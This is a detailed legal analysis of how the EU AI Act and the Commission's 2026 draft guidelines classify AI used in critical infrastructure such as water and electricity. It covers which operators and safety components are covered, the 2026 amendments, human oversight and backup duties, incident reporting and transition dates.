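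Two footnotes on the same pages exclude oil and hydrogen from the energy sector. Both cite point 1(c) of "Annex III" to the CER Directive for these subsectors, but the directive has only one annex and lists hydrogen at point 1(e). The errors have no legal effect, but they suggest that the Commission had not yet checked this part closely.

The Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production because the CER Directive leaves nuclear-specific matters to separate treaties and laws. An AI system that protects a nuclear plant's connection to the grid could still be high-risk, while one that monitors the reactor would be outside point 2. This is the least worrying of the three exclusions, since specialised safety regulators already oversee nuclear operators.

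The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The public could comment on the draft until 23 June, and the Commission also has to consult the AI Board, a body of national representatives. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that governments discussed market surveillance, prohibited practices and staff training in AI at the Board's 18 November meeting, but does not mention the classification guidelines. It is therefore still unclear whether the condition on operators will survive.

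### Does the reading fit the law?

The Commission's approach has good practical reasons behind it. A list of named operators makes clear who is covered, whereas people could dispute whether each pump is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". The list also limits the strictest rules to operators whose failure would affect many people, in line with the Act's stated concern with large-scale harm. Small water suppliers are numerous, and expensive rules could deter them from buying useful safety software. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* observes that the Commission "resisted pressure" to read the high-risk category expansively, and cites recitals that call for a proportionate and targeted approach.

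The AI Act's wording is harder to reconcile with the view that its critical infrastructure rules cover only operators named by a government. The Act uses the CER Directive's term "critical infrastructure", which the Directive defines separately from "critical entity". Only the definition of "critical entity" depends on a government's decision. Legislators could have used that term if they had wanted to limit the rules to named operators.

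Under the directive, a government must check that an operator's "critical infrastructure" is on its territory before it can name that operator. The infrastructure must therefore already be critical at that point. If it became critical only through the naming, the government could never carry out the check.

The Commission does not really resolve this difficulty. Its draft starts from the list of essential services, which matches each service to the types of operator that governments "may" identify as critical, but then moves to operators that governments *have* identified. The first group includes every drinking water supplier except those that distribute water as a sideline. The second might include a few dozen in a large country, or fewer. The list supports requiring that the operator be of the right type, which would be a much easier condition to satisfy.

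One of the Act's recitals supports the same reading. It describes critical digital infrastructure by reference to point 8 of the CER Directive's annex, which lists types of company without naming individual ones. The recital refers to the annex only there, so one could argue that the legislators wanted to use the directive's categories for digital infrastructure and the ordinary meaning of the words for water, gas and the other sectors.

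The reading is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft, where the Commission writes that classification under Annex III "will have a uniform effect throughout all Member States" and depends only on the system's intended purpose. If each country names its own critical operators, the same product can be high-risk in one country and not in its neighbour because two ministries chose different thresholds. The Commission could answer that the rule is uniform and only the facts it applies to differ, but that answer is weaker where a government's own decision creates those facts.

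The definition of critical infrastructure in Article 3(62) applies throughout the Act. For example, a "serious incident" includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If Article 3(62) covers only named operators, an AI failure that permanently wrecks an unnamed utility's network would not count under that heading, though it might under the headings for death, injury or damage to property. The Commission could avoid this by applying its condition only to classification, but "critical infrastructure" would then have two meanings in the same law.

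The wording alone favours the broader reading. A court would also consider the Act's purpose, however, and on that point the Commission's argument about scale has some force. The question could reach the Court of Justice if a national authority treated an unnamed operator's system as high-risk and the company challenged the decision. That is very unlikely to happen before December 2027. Until then, a company that relies on the guidelines risks a court later disagreeing with them.

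### When the seller doesn't know

Providers bear most of the duties for high-risk systems and must decide whether a system is high-risk before putting it on the market. On the Commission's reading, the answer depends on whether the customer is a critical operator, which the customer may be unwilling to disclose. Governments also have reason to keep lists of critical operators confidential, because attackers could use them to choose targets.

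The Commission answers this objection in paragraphs 191 and 192, arguing that its reading does not force anyone to disclose anything. A provider can choose to build to the high-risk standard regardless of the buyer. A critical entity can write that standard into its tender or contract without explaining why. Other operators might also ask for it for reasons of security, liability or good management, so the request would not identify the buyer as a critical entity. The Commission adds that suppliers to European infrastructure already work under confidentiality terms.

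This is a reasonable answer about secrecy, but it works only if enough unnamed operators also pay for the higher standard. If hardly any do, requesting it identifies the buyer.

The Commission's answer is incomplete as an account of legal duties. The Act is supposed to impose requirements on the provider, but the Commission describes a provider that "may choose" to comply and a customer that "may require" compliance. The draft also does not clearly settle whether a company that sells pump software to water utilities in general, without asking about their status, intends its product for critical entities. Paragraph 190 refers to systems "used by" a named entity, while the later paragraphs refer to systems "intended to be used by" one. Under the first wording, the company could break the law because of a fact it had no way of learning. Under the second, it might avoid the duties by stating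 in its terms that the product is not for critical entities.

That second strategy would move the burden to the customer. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A designated utility that bought the excluded product anyway could become responsible for technical documentation on software it did not write. A careful utility would ask for a compliant product, as the Commission expects, but only if its staff knew about the rule.

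Outsourcing creates another uncertainty. Several parts of Annex III cover AI that public authorities use or that others use "on their behalf", and the Commission explains that this phrase prevents authorities from avoiding the rules by hiring contractors. Point 2 has no such phrase. If a named utility pays an engineering firm to run its network, and the firm uses its own AI controller, the user is arguably the firm, which no government has named. A court might well find that the utility is still using the system through its contractor. The draft's paragraphs on the condition don't address this case.

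### The same pump controller at two utilities

Suppose a software company sells an AI system that controls water pumps and stops them when pressure threatens to burst a main. Two utilities in the same country buy it. One supplies 600,000 people in a city through several mains and has a control room staffed day and night. The other supplies 9,000 people in a mountain valley through a single main and has two technicians. The government designates water suppliers with more than 100,000 users as critical, so it designates the city utility but not the valley utility.

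Both systems meet the sector condition and have a protective function. The city's controller is high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 its design must let people oversee and stop it. The valley's controller has the same code and does the same job, but under the draft the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to it, a reading McCann FitzGerald shares.

A fault in the city would affect far more people, which is the argument for starting there. But a fault may be worse for each household in the valley. If the controller misreads a sensor and the main bursts, the water has no second route, and the two technicians may live an hour away. The valley arguably has the greater need for a tested way to take over by hand.

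The government could still name the valley utility under the CER Directive, which lists isolation and the lack of an alternative supplier among the factors to weigh. A ministry that relied on a single population threshold would miss it. In a neighbouring country with a threshold of 5,000, the government would name an identical utility, and the same controller would be high-risk there.

The software company might then build one compliant version and sell it to everybody. The valley would get a product that people can oversee, although the AI Act doesn't require the utility to train anyone to do so. Or the company might sell a cheaper version to customers that don't ask for compliance, and the likely buyers would be small utilities with tight budgets.

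The broader reading would put both controllers in the high-risk class, provided the valley's supply counts as an essential service. It would also raise the cost of selling to small utilities. If the company decided not to sell in the valley because of the paperwork, the technicians would keep whatever they had before, perhaps a simple mechanical relief valve. Under either reading of the law, that could be safer or less safe than the AI.

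The status of the valley's system can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the utility installs the controller in 2028 and the government lowers its threshold at the 2030 review. The utility then becomes a critical entity, and its controller is high-risk under the wording of paragraph 190. But the provider had to assess the controller before the sale, when it was not high-risk. It is unclear from the Commission's paragraphs on named entities whether anyone must then bring the system up to standard, and if so, who. A review could also take an operator off the list, and its controller would then no longer need human oversight under the Act.

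## Which AI functions count as safety components

A government's decision to designate a utility as critical does not by itself make any of the utility's AI tools high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III covers only tools that serve as safety components in managing and operating the infrastructure. The Act defines "safety component" broadly, but in its draft guidelines the European Commission interprets the term much more narrowly for power grids and water networks than for lifts and gas boilers. Many of the hard cases come from that difference.

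### The definition and its 2026 amendment

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" for that product or system, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A smoke detector meets the first test. Software that closes a lift's doors may meet only the second, because it is meant to move people efficiently but a fault could injure someone.

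Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property. The infrastructure must also be able to function without them. The recital's two examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Courts can use a recital to interpret the Act's articles, but not to override them.

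The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the start dates, changed the definition. It kept both tests but added that a component passes the purpose test if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The legislators said they did this because providers could not apply the old wording with confidence, which risked making too many systems high-risk.

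The Digital Omnibus on AI also added two paragraphs to Article 6 of the AI Act, shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

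The purpose test in the definition of a safety component is now narrower, but legislators left the failure test unchanged in Article 3 and repeated it in Article 6. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the definition as narrower. Paragraph 1a applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so its exception should cover infrastructure as well as products. An optimiser is therefore excluded only if its failure would not endanger anyone.

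The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers to check whether systems they had classed as safety components still qualify. The new paragraphs of Article 6 may not apply until 2 August 2028, eight months after the infrastructure rules begin, according to a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. If so, Article 3(14), which already contains the failure test, would govern alone in the meantime.

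The Commission wrote its draft before the amending law was adopted, so it quotes the old definition. The consultation closed on 23 July, 15 days after the adoption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* says the Commission had extended the consultation by a month. The draft chapter on infrastructure contains nothing like paragraph 1b, which the final version will have to address.

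### Six functions that qualify

For infrastructure, the European Commission starts from the protective job that the AI system itself does. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would otherwise injure people or damage property. Under paragraph 184 of the draft, it counts "only if" it performs one of six functions:

1. It detects situations that may directly lead to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure.
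2. It detects a need for maintenance or inspection that would be dangerous to skip, such as a worn part.
3. It prevents harm, for example by stopping an operation from starting when something looks abnormal.
4. It controls or limits harm by adjusting how part of the infrastructure behaves.
5. It reduces the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop.
6. It controls or supervises another system that performs a safety function.

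The Commission's chapter on regulated products has a similar list, but it only gives examples of what safety functions "may include". The infrastructure chapter's list is exhaustive, and every entry except the one on supervising another safety system also refers to the physical integrity of the infrastructure.

Governments designate operators as critical because losing their service would hurt people, but an AI function counts as a safety component only if its failure could break equipment or directly injure someone. A power cut can stop lifts, traffic signals and medical equipment in people's homes while leaving every cable and transformer intact. The Commission says that one traffic tool may affect the availability of services, but that this doesn't make it responsible for harm. A tool that could only cause a power cut would therefore not count as a safety component, even though Recital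 55 lists appreciable disruption of social and economic life among the dangers the rules should address.

### What the Commission leaves out

Paragraph 181 of the draft excludes AI that is "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". The exclusion covers software that handles trouble tickets for a telecoms network, predicts network load or tunes the network to customers' needs. It also covers systems that only pass data along without controlling its content or destination.

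The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as a breach of someone's rights, and those designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. The second exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own example of a covered system, AI that guards the perimeter of an electricity site with cameras, radar and drones. Perimeter security is meant to stop intruders, who are third parties. The Commission may have had online intermediaries in mind, since it mentions them in the same sentence as the exclusion, but the wording is broader.

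AI tools used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The Commission's examples include decoy systems that lure attackers and software that spots stolen passwords. Recital 55 firmly supports this exclusion, though it is not an obvious policy choice, because an attacker who gets into a control system can damage equipment. For products, however, the Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people. A security monitor in a connected machine might therefore qualify, while a similar monitor on a national grid does not.

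### One grid operator's tools

Suppose a government has named an electricity network operator as a critical entity, and the operator uses all nine of the Commission's examples for electricity in a single control room.

| Tool | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control at the site perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
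| Anomaly detection that helps improve how the grid runs | No | A person checks the results |
| Outage warnings to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, and it doesn't act by itself |
| Demand forecasting to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to harm |
| Consumption forecasts and recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
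| Cybersecurity monitoring | No | Solely for cybersecurity |
| Photo checks of newly installed meters | No | Advises the worker on errors |

Excluding the meter photos is unlikely to be controversial, but the imbalance forecast is a harder case. Supply and demand on a power grid have to match almost moment by moment, and operators call a mismatch an imbalance. The tool in the Commission's example predicts imbalances, for instance in 15-minute steps, under the supervision of a staff member. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and electricity traders, lead to poor choices about which power stations should run, and affect grid stability, which can disrupt supply. It still excludes the tool because it considers the link to harm indirect.

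Excluding forecasting tools makes some sense. Human decisions, reserve power stations and automatic protection equipment all stand between a bad forecast and a blackout, and a rule that covered every indirect cause would include nearly all the operator's software. But the Commission includes other tools that could cause harm only indirectly. It counts a public transport translation tool as high-risk, though a mistranslation by itself injures nobody, and also a tool that predicts sewage overflows, because they might reach drinking water.

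The Commission excludes the outage-warning tool because, even if the system wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created". This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed outages, although the Commission counts both as failures in its chapter on products. A missed warning does no extra harm if staff still watch the grid by other means, but it can do a lot of harm if they have come to rely on the tool.

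In August 2003, the alarm system in an Ohio utility's control room failed without any warning. It was conventional software that informed operators but had no control over the grid. For more than an hour, the operators did not realize they were losing track of their own grid, and the blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Other failures contributed, including overgrown trees touching power lines.

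### Similar tools on opposite sides

The two anomaly detectors in the table could be the same product. Both detect unusual patterns in data from the running grid and report them to a person. Staff use one detector's results for live decisions, such as whether to shut something down, and the other's for later improvements. This difference is hard to see in the software, so whether each detector counts as a safety component has to depend on the provider's description.

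The European Commission assesses a provider's description of its system by reading the instructions, advertising and technical documents together. It will not accept a clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if the sales material promotes them. If a vendor markets an anomaly detector or a general-purpose AI assistant for any purpose, without consistently ruling out live safety decisions, the whole product may be high-risk under the Commission's reading.

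Likewise, some maintenance tools count as safety components and others don't. AI that detects worn parts is on the list of six functions, but the Commission excludes both of its examples of predictive maintenance, for roads and for gas pipelines. One can reconcile these by asking whether anything else would catch the fault. If an AI inspection is the only check on a critical valve, missing a crack could directly cause an accident, but if engineers also inspect the valve, the AI only adds to their work. This distinction would be workable, but it depends on the customer's maintenance routine, which the provider may not know.

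The Commission's examples of systems that only detect problems are harder to reconcile. It excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect problems but cannot intervene. Yet it counts water pressure sensors and systems that recognise heavy objects on a weak bridge as safety components, although they cannot intervene either. It compares the bridge system to an emergency button, an extra precaution that isn't needed to run the bridge. For roads, though, it cites the fact that traffic "can function without" a predictive maintenance tool as a reason to exclude it. That reasoning is at odds with Recital 55, which describes safety components as things the infrastructure can do without.

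It is also unclear how human involvement affects classification. The European Commission's general rule is that it "has no effect on the classification" of a system, because it doesn't change what the system is for. But the Commission excludes the outage-warning tool partly because it only adds to the options of the people in the control centre, and the second anomaly detector partly because a human operator checks its findings. Sending a message and tripping a switch are arguably different functions, whoever supervises them. That distinction explains why an automatic safe stop counts as a safety component and a warning doesn't, but not why the first anomaly detector counts, since it also only supports human decisions.

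A company could replace an automatic shutdown with an alert that asks an operator to press a button, then cite these examples to argue that its product now only informs. The operator might depend on the AI just as much as before, with perhaps a minute to decide. The Commission warns that a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement, but that warning appears in its discussion of a separate exemption, not in the infrastructure chapter.

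Splitting a system into modules is less likely to avoid high-risk classification. The Commission treats AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, including chains of AI agents that trigger one another's actions. If a demand forecast fed directly into an AI controller that disconnected customers to prevent grid collapse, the two would probably count as a single safety component.

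### The neglected failure test

Most of these difficulties come from judging infrastructure tools almost entirely by their purpose. In its chapter on products, the European Commission gives the purpose and failure tests equal weight. It describes the purpose test as based on intent, which the provider largely controls, and the failure test as based on consequences and risk, which the provider controls less. For the failure test, it looks for evidence in the system's architecture and the ways the system can fail.

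AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, for example, is a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety function. A lane-keeping assistant that could steer into another car qualifies for the same reason, as does software that directs pesticide spraying and might not account for people nearby. A purely theoretical chance of failure is not enough, and neither is a failure that would cause only inconvenience or financial loss.

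Under this test, an optimiser that runs a water works' pumps at night would be a safety component if a bad schedule could cause a pressure surge that burst a main, even though its purpose is to save electricity. It would not be one if the worst outcome were a larger electricity bill. The draft's list of six functions would probably exclude the optimiser in both cases.

The Commission does not openly reject the failure test in its infrastructure chapter. It says there that it assesses systems "primarily" by their protective function, which allows for other criteria, but four paragraphs later its list of six functions rules them out. Some of its road examples still rely on the failure test. It includes an intelligent traffic control system partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock, block ambulances and make accidents more likely. The same reasoning would seem to cover the imbalance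 forecast. The Commission's web page on the Act also describes this category as safety components whose failure could put the life and health of citizens at risk.

### When a backup counts

Under paragraph 186 of the draft, whether an AI system is a safety component depends partly on whether a backup also directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. Article 3(14) doesn't mention this factor. The pipeline tool is excluded partly because "existing safety systems remain independently operational", and the demand forecast partly because other systems handle the core safety functions.

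Suppose an AI controller stops a pump when pressure rises, and a mechanical relief valve opens at a slightly higher pressure. If the AI misses the rise, the valve should still protect the main. The valve would be a reason to leave the controller out of the high-risk class, and without it the controller would more clearly belong there.

This is reasonable as engineering, because an independent backup makes a failure less dangerous, but it creates problems as a rule for classifying products. The provider has to classify the controller before selling it, but the valve belongs to the utility, which may remove it years later. The valve may also seize up, or the controller and the backup may depend on the same faulty sensor. Paragraph 186 does not require anyone to show that the backup is independent, tested or maintained. A backup can therefore help take a system out of the rules on human oversight,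 even though the Act does nothing to ensure that the backup stays in place.

The paragraph also fits poorly with the purpose test, because a backup doesn't change what the controller is for. A backup does change what happens when the controller fails, so the paragraph would make sense as part of the failure test, which the Commission otherwise hardly applies to infrastructure. It is unclear how much weight the paragraph carries, because the Commission counts AI fire alarm controllers in data centres as high-risk even though data centres usually have more than one form of fire protection.

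### Is the narrow reading justified?

The best reasons for the Commission's approach are practical. A provider knows what its software is for, but it may know little about how a failure would spread through each customer's network. With a list of functions, it can determine before the sale whether its software counts as a safety component. Compliance is also expensive, especially while technical standards are missing. The European Parliament and Council said that late standards and late national arrangements had made the burden heavier than expected. According to the Parliament, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

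Supporters also see the amended rules as more proportionate. ERTICO, a European association for intelligent transport, approves of them in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* for this reason and because they are friendlier to innovation. Engineers normally protect a grid in layers, with automatic equipment that disconnects a faulty line whether or not anyone forecast the fault. If every advisory tool required the same paperwork as that equipment, utilities might buy fewer of them and have less warning of problems.

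This argument holds for tools that only supplement other precautions, but it weakens as people come to depend on them. A warning system can start as one precaution among many and, after a few years and some staff cuts, become the only one that anyone watches. The draft's account of the outage-warning tool does not make its exclusion depend on the control room keeping its older methods.

The legal text is a bigger obstacle to the narrow reading. Article 3(14) joins its two tests with "or", so a component can qualify under the failure test alone, and legislators reinforced that test in 2026 when they could have deleted it. Recital 55 leans towards protective systems and is the Commission's best textual support, but it also mentions the dangers that follow when such components fail. The narrow reading is therefore most defensible for tools that only advise and where independent protection exists,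 and least defensible for optimisers that directly control equipment and could injure someone if they went wrong.

Until a court decides, the draft guidelines will have more influence than legal force. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so that a provider who departs from them will need a well-documented reason. This mostly affects providers who want a less strict classification than the guidelines give. A provider who accepts the Commission's exclusion of an outage-warning tool is unlikely to face questions unless something goes wrong.

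### The Article 6(3) filter

A system that does count as a safety component can still leave the high-risk class through Article 6(3), which lawyers call the filter. It is open to Annex III systems that perform one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human judgement unless someone properly reviews it
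- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

Legislators seem to have written these conditions for decisions about people, and the European Commission illustrates them mainly with school admissions, visas and benefits. They are less suited to equipment such as pumps and cables. A utility might use the filter for software that checks an engineer's finished switching plan for errors, if that software counted as a safety component at all. The Commission says that none of the exceptions applies to the fire alarm controller in a data centre, because it directly prevents damage and injury. The exceptions probably don't apply to most other real safety components either. The filter also can't be used for any system that profiles people, which could matter for perimeter software that assesses individuals' behaviour to predict who is a threat.

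Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter may be narrower than many providers expect. The Commission treats advice to a human operator as preparatory only if it is general background information. It considers a specific recommendation decisive, so a system that makes one cannot use this exemption. This is much stricter than its treatment of the grid tools, which can make recommendations and issue outage warnings but avoid high-risk classification because they only provide information.

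A provider that uses the filter must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendment reduced the information required for registration but kept the duty to register. A provider that concludes that its tool is not a safety component has none of these duties, because Annex III never covered the tool. The Commission excluded the imbalance forecast and the outage warnings at this earlier stage, so authorities have no register of where utilities use them.

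### The separate route for regulated products

Some infrastructure AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) whether or not the government has designated its operator as critical. To qualify, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also require an independent conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before it goes on sale. The AI can qualify even if it is supplied separately, as a software update or a remote service.

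The laws in Annex I cover products including lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, cableways, radio equipment, and equipment for places where gas or dust might explode. The European Commission gives the example of AI that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown. Such a system would be high-risk if a refinery used it in equipment that needed third-party assessment, even though point 2 of Annex III omits oil and even if no government had designated the refinery. Because this route uses the full definition of a safety component, it can also cover an optimiser whose failure would be dangerous.

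Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission thinks that using this option doesn't remove the AI from the high-risk class. Osborne Clarke observes that this reading covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. Under the amending law, however, a product's need for an outside assessment doesn't make its AI high-risk if the assessment is required solely because of something other than health and safety, such as the product's use of the radio spectrum.

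High-risk status has weaker immediate effects for some of these products. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, but mostly do not apply directly to those in Section B, which include rail systems and civil aviation. The EU has to write equivalent requirements, including human oversight, into its rail and aviation rules. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery, which includes many industrial pumps and turbines, from Section A to Section B. They told the Commission to add the AI requirements to the machinery rules in time for 2 August 2028, when the obligations for AI in regulated products begin.

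Even for Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already protect people equally well, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. Point 2 leaves out rail signalling, so AI used for it is classed as high-risk mainly through the product route. Signallers will not have a legal right to AI they can oversee until the rail rules grant one.

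## What a covered system must have in the EU, and what an uncovered one still has

Once the AI Act treats a utility's pump controller as high-risk, both the company that sells it and the utility that runs it take on duties, and the seller has many more. Articles 9 to 15 contain the core of the seller's duties, which *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits into 87 requirements. It classes 27 as aimed at risks specific to AI, such as staff trusting a system too readily, 40 as calling for a procedure and 20 as calling for a document. This split is approximate, because the four people who sorted the requirements all worked in AI at the same institution and agreed least about the 27 AI-specific ones. It still suggests that compliance is mostly procedure and record-keeping, with a smaller share of engineering.

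### Managing risks before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must list the foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revise the estimates as it gains experience. It must remove the dangers through design where technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. Before selling the AI system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act does not define an acceptable level, so in practice the provider makes the first judgement.

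The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The maker of the pump controller has to consider a pressure sensor that drifts, but doesn't have to solve the problem of a utility that later cuts its night shift. For infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, unless product safety law requires an independent one.

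### The power to override

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the utility puts in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
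- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

People must have these abilities, but the Act doesn't oblige them to use any of them at a given moment. For example, nobody has to approve a pump shutdown before the controller carries it out. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

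The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the utility to carry out. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, and the abilities on the list apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider of a controller that acts within milliseconds could therefore argue that nobody can override individual actions at that speed, and offer only a way to switch the whole system off.

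"A safe state" is also harder to define for infrastructure than for most machines. A stopped lift is usually safe, but stopping a pump to protect the main leaves the town without water after a day. Article 14 covers bringing the AI system to a safe halt, but doesn't clearly require the service to continue afterwards.

### Is a fallback plan compulsory?

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a backup plan. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and requires technical and organisational measures to that end. Providers may achieve this robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Schnitzer and colleagues left sentences built on "may" out of their count because they permit something without requiring it. By that rule, the only mention of backup plans in these articles is not a requirement.

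This reading seems right, but other articles narrow the choice. If a controller's failure could burst a main and no design change removes the danger, the provider can hardly call the remaining risk acceptable without some backup. In practice, Article 9 therefore requires a technical backup for such systems.

Even then, the backup only has to control the danger, so a second sensor or a relief valve might be enough. Articles 9 to 15 don't require the provider or the utility to prepare a crew to keep the water running by hand, so the Act guarantees an override more firmly than a fallback.

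### What the utility has to do

Under Article 26, the utility, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system at their workplace.

The Act lets the utility organise its own resources and sets no minimum staffing or response time, so one supervisor could watch forty pumping stations if the instructions allowed it.

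The hardest duty applies when the utility has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when staff use it as instructed. The utility must then inform the provider or distributor and the national authority, and suspend its use of the system. It could do this in an afternoon if its staff still run the pumps by hand now and then, but if they have lost the skill, it would have to choose between breaking the AI Act and cutting off the supply. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

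### Where the Act is lighter on infrastructure

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must normally assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 exempts the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, which is understandable because a pump controller doesn't decide who gets a loan or a benefit. But the exemption also means that utilities don't have to write down their oversight arrangements or what they will do if the risks materialise, because the assessment is the only document in which the Act requires deployers to do so.

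Registration is also lighter for infrastructure systems. They go on a national register, while providers of other Annex III systems enter them in an EU database, as the European Commission's *Article 49* page explains. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database tells infrastructure providers to contact their national authorities. Security is a plausible reason, because a European list of the AI that protects grids and water mains would interest an attacker. Oddly, a provider has to register an infrastructure tool in the EU database if it uses the Article 6(3) filter to take the tool out of the high-risk class, but not if it accepts the high-risk label.

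Enforcement is also national. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except those under point 2. The same national government can therefore name the critical operators, keep the register of their AI and supervise the providers.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they generally have 15 days, but only ten if the system may have caused a death and two for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) issued in September 2025 ties "serious" to an imminent threat, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A two-day blackout that ends with every customer reconnected could be serious without being irreversible, in which case the provider would have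 to report it only if it met another test, such as serious harm to someone's health.

The draft would narrow reporting further where equivalent rules already exist, such as the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. Only violations of fundamental rights would then need a report under the AI Act, and other incidents would be reported under the equivalent rules. The Act's own exception is for providers that are themselves subject to equivalent rules, so it most clearly fits a grid operator that built its own AI. If that AI failed, the cybersecurity authority might find out quickly, but the AI authority might find out only if the two share information.

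### The dates, and systems already in use

Neither the provider nor the utility has to meet the main duties yet. For Annex III systems, the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers all start on 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendments did not postpone incident reporting or registration, but these apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify infrastructure AI as high-risk do not apply yet.

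Many systems will be exempt even after that date, because the Act applies to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. According to a recital by the European Parliament and Council, what counts is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on sale. A vendor that sells one pump controller in November 2027 can therefore still sell the same model to other cities in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided the design stays the same. According to McCann FitzGerald, the AI Act doesn't apply to such systems at all, which would also free the utilities that use them from Article 26.

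This rule saves operators from having to replace working equipment, which matters because their machines last for decades. It also gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards, since a safety update that significantly changed the design would trigger all the requirements.

It is unclear what counts as a significant change. The original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee. Older systems never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare a change with. It is equally unclear whether retraining a model on new data changes its "design".

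Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's (2026) timeline shows. A water service run by a city department would have to meet this deadline, while a private utility with an identical controller would not. Many European utilities are city-owned companies, and the provisions on older systems don't make clear whether the deadline applies to them.

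### What still binds an operator without AI duties

When an AI system falls outside the high-risk class, the other protection that remains depends on the reason. If a government has named the operator but the AI, such as an outage-warning tool in a grid control room, isn't a safety component, the operator still has duties under the CER Directive. So does a named railway or oil refinery in a sector that point 2 omits. If the government hasn't named the operator, neither the CER duties nor the AI duties apply, because on the Commission's reading both depend on the same decision.

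The CER Directive gives a named operator nine months from notification to assess the risks that could disrupt its service, including accidents. By ten months after notification, it must have measures in place to prevent incidents, limit their effects and recover from them, all described in a resilience plan. For recovery, it must consider business continuity and alternative supply chains. The operator must normally send a first report of a significant disruption within 24 hours. An operator notified in August 2026 would need its plan by June 2027, about six months before the AI duties start.

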